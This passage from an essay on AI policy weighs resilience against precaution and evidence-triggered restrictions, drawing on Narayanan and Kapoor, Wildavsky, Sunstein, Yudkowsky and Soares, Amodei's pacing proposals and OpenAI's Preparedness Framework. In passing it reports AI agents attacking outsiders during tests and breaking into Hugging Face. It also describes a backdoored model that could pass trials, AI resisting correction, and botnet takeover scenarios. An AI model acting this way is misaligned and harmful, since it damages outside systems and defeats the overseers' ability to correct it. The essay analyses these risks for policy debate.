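| Risk analysis | Experts estimate the risk from available data, and regulators reduce it to an acceptable level | It puts different risks on a common scale | New technologies offer little data | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Regulators delay or restrict the technology until someone shows that it is safe | It suits possible catastrophes | It usually ignores the harm of going without the technology | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
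| Liability | Whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards | It compensates victims and deters carelessness | Victims may be unable to prove the cause, or the firm may be bankrupt | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | People prepare in advance to detect harm, limit it and recover | It responds to real harms and lets the technology proceed | Monitoring is costly, and it is hard to design a back-up for an unknown problem | Artificial intelligence |

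Risk analysis can go badly wrong even for familiar substances. Estimates of the danger from dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, have differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence, depending on the assumptions. Precaution is also poorly defined. Marchant and Stevens complain that most of its supporters won't say how much evidence of risk should trigger a restriction, or what a developer must show to have it lifted.

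Marchant and Stevens's tools for resilience are more coercive than the word suggests. Some are procedural, such as compulsory reviews every few years, rules that expire unless renewed, and monitoring of products after sale, while others are substantive, such as product recalls, stockpiles, "kill switches", and bonds that developers must post to pay for possible damage. Stronger powers after release can also reduce the pressure on regulators to be cautious beforehand. The US Department of Agriculture loses its authority over a genetically modified crop once the crop is approved, and Marchant and Stevens think this probably makes the department too strict before approval.

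One of their examples is a European Medicines Agency pilot that ran from 2014 to 2016. It let a small group of patients have a drug early, with wider approval to depend on further trials and on data from ordinary use. The agency judged the pilot a success, but Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care replied that neither the agency nor the industry had worked out how data from ordinary use could support reliable conclusions about benefit and harm. An AI policy that allows release now and relies on monitoring later could have the same problem if nobody has decided what the monitors should measure.

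Marchant and Stevens recommend a mix of all four approaches rather than resilience alone, and they accept that the case for acting in advance is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. They put the modified flu virus under precaution for that reason. In 2017, they put AI under resilience because they considered the risks of superintelligence too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. Someone who now thinks an advanced AI system resembles the virus could accept their whole framework and put that system under precaution instead.

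### Wildavsky and Thierer

An older source of the preference for resilience is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He thought modern governments relied too much on anticipation, and he mocked their ideal as "trial without error".

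His case starts from the observation that the same thing can be both safe and dangerous. A new drug may poison some patients and save others, so a regulator who blocks it to prevent the poisonings also stops it from saving patients. Nobody can be sure which effect is larger until people try the drug. *Risk and Safety*, a later article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, adds that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is and what will effectively prevent it. Resilience requires much less prediction, but it does need a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity, which people can use on problems they did not expect. The Wildavskys therefore regard economic growth as a safety measure. They cite an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from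 his workplace.

Wildavsky did allow for prevention. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book and several others, he preferred anticipation when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he wanted more resilience. By that rule, an unforeseen harm always calls for resilience, however large it might be.

Short thought this went too far. Wildavsky had argued that because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, new things must on balance make people safer. Short answered that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through careful public health monitoring. He doubted that this monitoring would have developed under governments as passive as Wildavsky seemed to want. This objection weakens Wildavsky's preference for markets more than it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's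 position, since they want governments to pay for monitoring. Short also complained that trial and error can be unfair, because it may benefit society as a whole while harming people who had no say in it. That complaint applies more strongly to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Short also drew attention to the book's point that back-up systems protect people only if they don't fail at the same time as the systems they back up. AI agents built on the same model may fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument against restrictions. They say that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, more of the economy will depend on each model and share its flaws.

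Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, applies a related idea to digital technology. His *Permissionless Innovation* argues that requiring innovators to get official approval first leads to fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. His definition of the term, quoted by Marchant and Stevens, is that people should be free to experiment by default unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and society can deal with any problems later. His *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) calls bans and pauses on AI largely futile because many nations won't agree to them. He instead favors continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies to head off risks as they develop.

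Thierer's rule will never stop an unforeseen harm before release, because nobody can make a compelling case in advance against a harm that nobody has thought of. Limiting the damage then depends on how well society responds later. Narayanan and Kapoor at least describe the preparation this would take, and they would have the government do much of it.

### Extraordinary interventions

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the "normal technology" account of jobs and rejected its account of safety. As Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson (2026), report his view, AI's abilities emerge in ways that even its developers don't expect, and this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. He left the action vague, so they supplied a definition. An intervention is more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

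- It is precautionary, so it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits a toolmaker because criminals might misuse the tool.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

These marks place interventions on a scale, and each mark an intervention has raises the standard of justification. An intervention is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive measure would deal with the same risk. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and say that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. They regard American export controls on chips as modest. They object to licences for releasing models and to restrictions on open-weight models, which they think governments would have to keep tightening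 to enforce. They cite the American government's failed attempt to restrict encryption software as a warning.

The definition is useful partly because it separates cases that people tend to lump together. If Congress held the usual hearings and passed a law requiring a licence to train the largest models, the law could have the first two marks but would lack the third. The second mark fits deliberate misuse, where a criminal uses a company's model to harm someone, but it fits badly when a company's own agents attack outsiders during a test, as happened in the summer of 2026. The company was directly responsible in that case, so someone who accepts the definition should find it easier to justify restricting how the company runs its tests.

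The reply also makes clear that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. The argument about misuse depends on the *offence–defence balance*, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of computer security encouraging. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. These tools became mainly defensive because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems under test.

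That history also included a bad period. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and think it plausible that government action would have reduced the damage. They expect another rough transition with AI and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

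They write that resilience, unlike restrictions on release, imposes no costs on AI companies. This is true of paying for a hospital's cyber defences, but not of the transparency rules on their own list, or of the bonds and recalls that Marchant and Stevens count as resilience. These costs may well be worth paying, but they make the distinction between resilience and restrictions less clear than the reply suggests.

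### Does "speculative" mean unlikely?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that people don't know whether its true probability is zero but could find out through further observation or research. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. If an analyst puts the chance of one in the next decade at 10%, more data probably won't turn that estimate into a yes or no, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

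Calling a risk speculative means that it is unresolved. It could turn out to be nothing or a certainty, so the label is a reason to do research rather than to assume the risk is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that catastrophic misalignment will happen, for a separate reason. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owner would shut it down at once, long before anyone trusted such a system with something important. A deceptive system, which behaves well until it has gained power, is a harder case. They treat deception as an important engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a system's internal workings.

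The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this argument, since the agents misbehaved during trials and people found out. But the argument depends on early trials being safe for outsiders, and these were not. It also depends on bad behaviour showing up in trials, and the emergently misaligned model with a hidden trigger could have passed one.

The asteroid case also supports waiting better than the AI case does. The astronomers' 2% estimate came from a good physical model of orbits, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has a comparable model for AI. Astronomers also knew the date of the possible impact, which was seven years away. Research on misalignment has no such known deadline, and it may not give an answer before the systems in question are in use. When a question might stay open too long, it makes sense to fund some protection as well as research.

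Narayanan and Kapoor offer resilience as protection, which suits harms from which a society can recover. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat prevention, response and resilience as successive layers and argue that all three matter. Florin (2018), in *Resilience to Unexpected Impacts of Emerging Risks*, also pairs precaution with resilience for poorly understood threats that could be severe, partly to keep critical decisions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restricting AI is a poor form of precaution because it concentrates power and leaves society dependent on a single barrier. That is a serious reply, but it needs evidence about the effects of restrictions, and calling a risk "speculative" does not provide any.

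### If nobody builds the resilience

Marchant and Stevens advise relying less on precaution if someone can put strong resilience measures in place. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, the American government has not met this condition. They call its record on resilience underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research.

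Their explanation is mostly political. To build resilience, Congress has to pass laws and find money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to get warnings and help to thousands of hospitals and schools. American government has accumulated so many veto points and procedures that it does this badly. Restricting a handful of AI companies is far easier, because the president can do it alone and it has the moral appeal of placing the burden on those that create the risk.

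They reject restrictions even as a second best. If a country relies on keeping powerful AI in few hands and neglects its other defences, a single breakthrough that makes models cheap to train could leave it exposed, and the neglect would make the damage worse. They predict that policymakers will either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

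This is a persuasive reason to build resilience, but a weaker reason for a country that isn't building it to refuse restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government that pays to defend its hospitals does better than one that restricts the release of models. They say much less about whether restricting models is better than doing neither, and a government that follows only their advice against restrictions will end up doing neither. They do grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Whether it helps for longer depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

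Restrictions might be unenforceable or harmful even if resilience is never built, so the case against heavy prevention would still have some force. But it would only be an argument against one way of dealing with harm, without offering another. Anyone who opposes a restriction on these grounds should be able to name the defences that will replace it and say who is paying for them.

### What would make its holders change course

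Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes, and they give some idea of what to watch for. One sign would be rapid adoption of AI in highly consequential tasks, which might leave regulators unable to step in before serious harm occurred. They had seen no examples by April 2025. Another would be a shift in the offence–defence balance, because their claim that restricting cyber capabilities would backfire holds only while those capabilities favour defenders. Research could also show that the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment hold for real systems, in which case the risk would no longer be speculative.

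They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, and both matter to the wider argument that people will keep control of AI, partly because it won't far exceed what people can do with its help.

The prediction about persuasion is worded narrowly, with good reason, since the danger lies in people doing things that hurt them. The large experiment on policy opinions would not refute it, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion. Getting people to give a small bonus to charity probably wouldn't refute it either, since many do so willingly. But to test the prediction properly, researchers would have to persuade volunteers to harm themselves, and few ethics boards would allow that. The prediction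 could therefore stay unrefuted for a long time even if it is false.

The essay doesn't give numbers for how fast adoption would have to be or how many attacks would show that the balance had tipped, and it doesn't say who would decide. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson, press supporters of restrictions to say where they would draw the line, and warn that otherwise their demands will keep growing. It is fair to ask the same of Kapoor and Narayanan, especially about their advice to promote open model releases, the part they admit could make a dangerous AI harder to control. A government that followed this advice for three years and then changed its mind could stop encouraging new releases, but it could not withdraw the models people had already copied.

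## The case for preventing first

Wildavsky's advice to learn from errors depends on people surviving the error and having time to act on the lesson. Those who want to prevent AI harms first argue that trial and error fails when an error can't be undone, or when its effects spread faster than anyone can respond. They don't usually deny that trial and error made cars and aircraft safer.

Suppose a program like the Toronto worm doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours. If defenders need 36 hours to stop it, one infected computer becomes 64. If they need three days, it becomes 4,096, and if they need six days, nearly 17 million. Real programs slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, but until then, doubling the response time squares the number infected. A defence that coped with one program could do very badly against another that spreads twice as fast.

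A society could still recover from that after great losses, but not from extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Supporters of prevention base several arguments on this difference, and their demands range from a research programme to a worldwide ban.

### Precaution against catastrophe

The *precautionary principle* has many wordings, and some require much more than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two influential ones. Under the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. At the Wingspread conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment. Their wording doesn't require the damage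 to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, finds the Rio wording sensible but rejects the stronger kind (*The Paralyzing Principle*, 2002). He proposed two narrower principles instead. The first (*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, 2006) applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. In that case, he argues, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right, bought now for a small sum, to buy or sell later at a set price. A government might similarly pay to develop a way of pausing AI training, even if it doesn't currently want to use it.

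Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that governments should guard specially against the worst outcome whenever a catastrophe is possible, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of very large losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people is an expected loss of 100,000 lives, but a minister who hears "one in a thousand" may give it no further thought. Politicians also delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits would come much later.

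His remaining argument relies on the difference between *risk*, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and *uncertainty*, where they can't. One rule for decisions under uncertainty is *maximin*, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can allow a new kind of AI system now or hold it back for five years. Allowing it might bring enormous benefits or a catastrophe, while holding it back would at worst mean losing five years of benefits. Under maximin, the government should wait, no matter how large the benefits or how unlikely the catastrophe.

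*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a version of Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation against existential risk without conclusive evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor start from nearly the same premise, that nobody can give a well-grounded probability of an AI catastrophe, but conclude that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such estimates. The two sides can therefore agree about how little anyone knows and still disagree about who should have to prove their case. Sunstein's principle also doesn't specify a precaution, so someone who accepts it could support anything from compulsory testing to a ban.

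### The argument that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The part of their argument that concerns trial and error runs roughly as follows:

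1. Developers shape a model through training and can't choose its goals directly, so its goals will probably differ from the ones they intended.
2. A system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would have reason to stop them from correcting it, and would succeed.
3. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to do this.
4. Whatever method controlled the weak systems must therefore work on a powerful one at the first attempt, under conditions that nobody could test.
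5. Engineers rarely get anything so difficult right the first time.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but after launch they can't reach it to fix a faulty valve. If the probe fails, they lose the mission but can build another.

They want an immediate worldwide ban on building superintelligence, because nobody knows how close a dangerous system is. Governments would gather advanced computer chips into places that inspectors can monitor. They suggest setting the limit for unmonitored chips very low, at about eight of the best chips from 2024, and would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more powerful. Countries would have to enforce the agreement even against those that refused to sign, by destroying a data centre as a last resort.

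The case for preventing first depends a lot on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last one that developers tested. If abilities grow in small steps, a misaligned system might try to escape while it is still bad at it, and developers could learn from the failed attempt, as they could from the incidents of 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that training a model until it stops misbehaving in tests may produce one that misbehaves only outside them. The emergently misaligned model with a hidden trigger shows that this is possible, although researchers planted the trigger deliberately. A Google DeepMind employee who signs as Xerxes described the difficulty this way: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

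This is a strong reason to distrust a clean test record. It doesn't show that disaster is nearly certain, because the first two steps would also have to hold for a kind of system that nobody has yet built. The argument also applies only to misaligned systems that people could not overpower. It gives no reason to block the sale of an agent that reorders insulin, and it has little bearing on criminals who use AI.

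### The argument from pace

Many people inside AI companies now make a less drastic argument, that AI's capabilities are improving faster than the work of making it safe. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then become too advanced for anyone to understand or control. Competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

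The signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote of needing "the option to buy time", which is very close to Sunstein's option. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today could sign the letter without contradiction.

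That probably helps explain the letter's wide support, though the support had limits. On the evening of publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Soares thought it was too weak. Mowshowitz reports his objection that "security measures" and "oversight" would do nothing against a self-improving superintelligence. Soares also found the opening, which called a good future "not guaranteed", too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, officials would close it at once. Those figures are his own summary of expert opinion on AI.

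After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason for slowing down. He said society may need time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On this view, a slower pace would give hospitals and power grids time to build the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan want before attackers get the next model.

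In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must actually slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

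There is some evidence of the acceleration. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate.

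In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He now calls current models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker models will apply to stronger ones. If current models are as useful for safety research as Amodei thinks, better ones may be even more useful, and slowing their arrival would delay that help. Slowing down makes sense if companies spend the extra time on safety, and if safety work gains more from that time than from having a better model sooner.

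His September plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for American legislation, while calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them:

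- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

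The fifth principle resembles a trigger, so Amodei's position overlaps with the middle view. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports as 14 days. Amodei said the wait could get longer. He also delayed the company's next training run by at least six weeks.

If each model helps to build the next and development itself takes no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. This would be a real limit if development became very fast, but it makes little difference while each generation takes many months. The wait also doesn't limit how much one generation improves on the last. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports.

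Others think Amodei wants to restrict the wrong activity. Responding to another of Amodei's policy essays, Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that rules on deployment would not be enough. In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

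### Thompson and the question of normality

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether the history of technology is any guide to AI. He calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best and wisest he has read on the subject. He agrees that new technologies normally destroy some jobs and create others, and that they often go through a dangerous early period before regulators catch up, as American coal mining and meatpacking did. But he also asks what follows if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. Cars changed the world, he notes, but they never turned themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. An AI that could build a better AI might do something comparable, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that such an AI will be possible by 2028.

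According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson calls AI abnormal because its abilities surprise even its developers, so people can't list the risks in advance. The discovery of emergent misalignment is good evidence that such surprises happen.

But surprise alone doesn't make a technology abnormal, since nobody expected smog from cars either. When a coal mine exploded, it killed the people inside, and legislators could then write rules for all the others. Thompson needs a reason to think an AI surprise could be too large or too fast for people to respond this way. Self-improvement might be one, because a system's abilities could change considerably between inspections. Without such a reason, his argument supports close monitoring at least as well as limits on release.

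The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI risk with the asteroid YR4. She argues that the danger from AI depends on adversaries and on billions of future choices about its use, so it is more like their other example, nuclear war. If so, research will leave much of the uncertainty in place, and a government that waits for it to clear may wait indefinitely. Yet oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies, including their opposition to restrictions, may still be correct even if AI is not normal, because a country must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

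### How far the demands differ

Marchant and Stevens complained that supporters of precaution seldom say what would justify lifting a restriction. The proposals for AI vary widely on this point.

| Proposal | What governments would do now | Would AI development stop? | When would the restriction end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible-harm principle (Sunstein) | Pay for the ability to prevent harm later | No | There is none until a government uses the option |
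| Catastrophic-harm principle (Sunstein) | Take special precautions against the worst case | It depends on the precaution | It depends on the precaution |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Ban superintelligence worldwide and monitor advanced chips | Yes, for more powerful general AI | No date; people would first have to know how to build it safely |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Support international work on tools for slowing AI | No | There is none yet |
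| Amodei's principles | Require assessments, testing, evaluators, waits and safety thresholds | No, but it could slow or stop for particular models | After the wait, or when the company meets the threshold |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development in the United States | Yes | The pause ends when federal rules exist; the ban is permanent |

A serious objection to one of these can be irrelevant to another, though politicians and journalists often describe them all as calls for a slowdown.

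### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein himself made the best-known objection to precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he wrote that the principle's strong form "leads in no directions at all". If a government must restrict anything that might cause harm, it must also restrict its own restrictions, because they might cause harm too. For example, people could die if medical AI is held back. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

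This defeats the Wingspread wording, taken literally. Sunstein's narrower principles mostly avoid the problem because they apply only to irreversible or catastrophic harm. Similarly, Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, places the burden of proof on those who want to act only when the possible harm is systemic and could bring total, irreversible ruin. A five-year delay in a cure may kill a great many people, but society can still correct its mistake.

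Maximin gives no clear answer if restriction could lead to a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Amodei opposes a halt partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. If that could be as bad as losing control of AI, a government has to judge which outcome is more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares largely avoid this problem because they want the ban to cover every country and think a superintelligence would be just as deadly whoever built it. But a country considering a ban of its own, as Sanders and Casar propose, still has to make that judgment.

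The open letter is almost untouched by the objection, since preparing a tool forbids nothing.

### Small probabilities of ruin

If a possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives an enormous number. A campaigner could then stop any experiment by describing a remote way it might end the world. The essay by oliviahelens is open to this criticism because it argues that the scale of the danger dwarfs its probability. Maximin is even more vulnerable because it ignores probabilities. Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle therefore needs a minimum standard of plausibility, such as a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen, though critics can reasonably ask who sets that standard.

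A small risk deserves more attention if people take it repeatedly. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing irreversible ruin. The chance of surviving 50 generations is then 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of ruin. This assumes that developers learn nothing. If they learned enough from each safe generation to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would stay below 2%. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Soares is about which case is closer to the truth.

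Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is the expected result, so their argument doesn't depend on small probabilities. People who reject their conclusion should therefore dispute the steps of the argument rather than accuse them of exaggerating a remote possibility. Amodei's warning about a botnet can also be judged on ordinary evidence. He gave a period of 6 to 12 months from September 2026, and people can watch whether agents come closer to being able to do what he described.

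### Who gains power from a restriction

Someone has to enforce any restriction, and whoever is allowed to continue may gain from it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials with power to stop it. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also warned that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let them keep competitors out. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to build "regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

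This objection is strongest against Amodei's version, because the leading companies would keep developing AI and would help set the common standards. It is much weaker against the open letter, though the design of the tools could favour some companies later. A worldwide ban would give no company an advantage, since none could build the forbidden systems, but inspectors would need authority over every large collection of chips on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that as necessary for survival, but a person who thinks the risk is small would find it very hard to accept.

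Supporters of pacing can reply that a race concentrates power too. Thompson notes that the first country to reach self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage over all others. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These measures would leave some power with courts and state legislatures.

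Critics who want stronger rules worry that companies will help write weak ones. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, expect case-by-case approval to legitimize dangerous work, because nobody can reliably tell which models are dangerous. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe is imminent. Common Dreams reports his suggestion that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

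## The case for restrictions triggered by evidence

Prevention-first proposals depend on people accepting restrictions while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The middle view is meant to work around that disagreement. Governments and companies would pay for tests and monitoring now, agree in advance which findings warrant restrictions, and restrict AI only when one of those findings appears.

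Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of *if-then commitments* in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment requires safeguards Y to be in place if an AI model has capability X, and requires the developer to delay release or development if they are not ready. People who expect the capability next year can support the commitment because it will soon force companies to act, while people who think the capability will never arrive can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing.

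The commitment also differs from waiting to see what happens. Strong safeguards can take years to build, so a company that means to keep its promise has to start work on them well before any test shows they are needed.

### From a capability to a safeguard

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He calls the capability that should trigger restrictions a *tripwire*. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

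The ideal test would be an uplift study in which such people tried to make and release a real weapon. Studies with harmless stand-ins are possible, but they are slow and expensive. Karnofsky therefore also describes a shortcut, in which a human expert plays a future AI and advises novices by text message. Researchers learn where the novices get stuck, and can turn the expert's answers into quick automated tests for real models.

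Answering the questions in the cheapest tests is much easier than guiding a whole weapons project, so these tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that answers worse than people working without AI is unlikely to be able to replace an expert. If a model answers well, the developer needs a better test to find out whether it could. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by adding the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near.

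A developer whose model reaches the threshold may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A red team checks the first condition by trying hard to extract the advice. If the developer can't meet both conditions, it should not release or even keep such a model, which probably means halting development when the warning signs appear. An open-weight release would fail the first condition because users can strip out the safeguards, although Karnofsky thinks the benefits of open models might outweigh some catastrophic risks.

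Companies have often acted without a clear finding of danger. The developers who strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. This matters for the middle view because restricting a model whenever nobody can demonstrate its safety is close to precaution, even though no one has shown evidence of harm. As models improve, they will pass more of the easy tests while the expensive studies are still under way, so companies will make more of these decisions in doubt. An if-then commitment should therefore specify what a company will do when the evidence is inconclusive.

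### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Astra

The most important trial of such restrictions so far took place under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is meant to guard against *severe harm*, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model rated *High* would significantly increase an existing danger and needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated *Critical* could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

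OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which no earlier model had received.

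Astra had scored 100% on a standard test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that could run commands on a victim's computer when the browser opened a single file.

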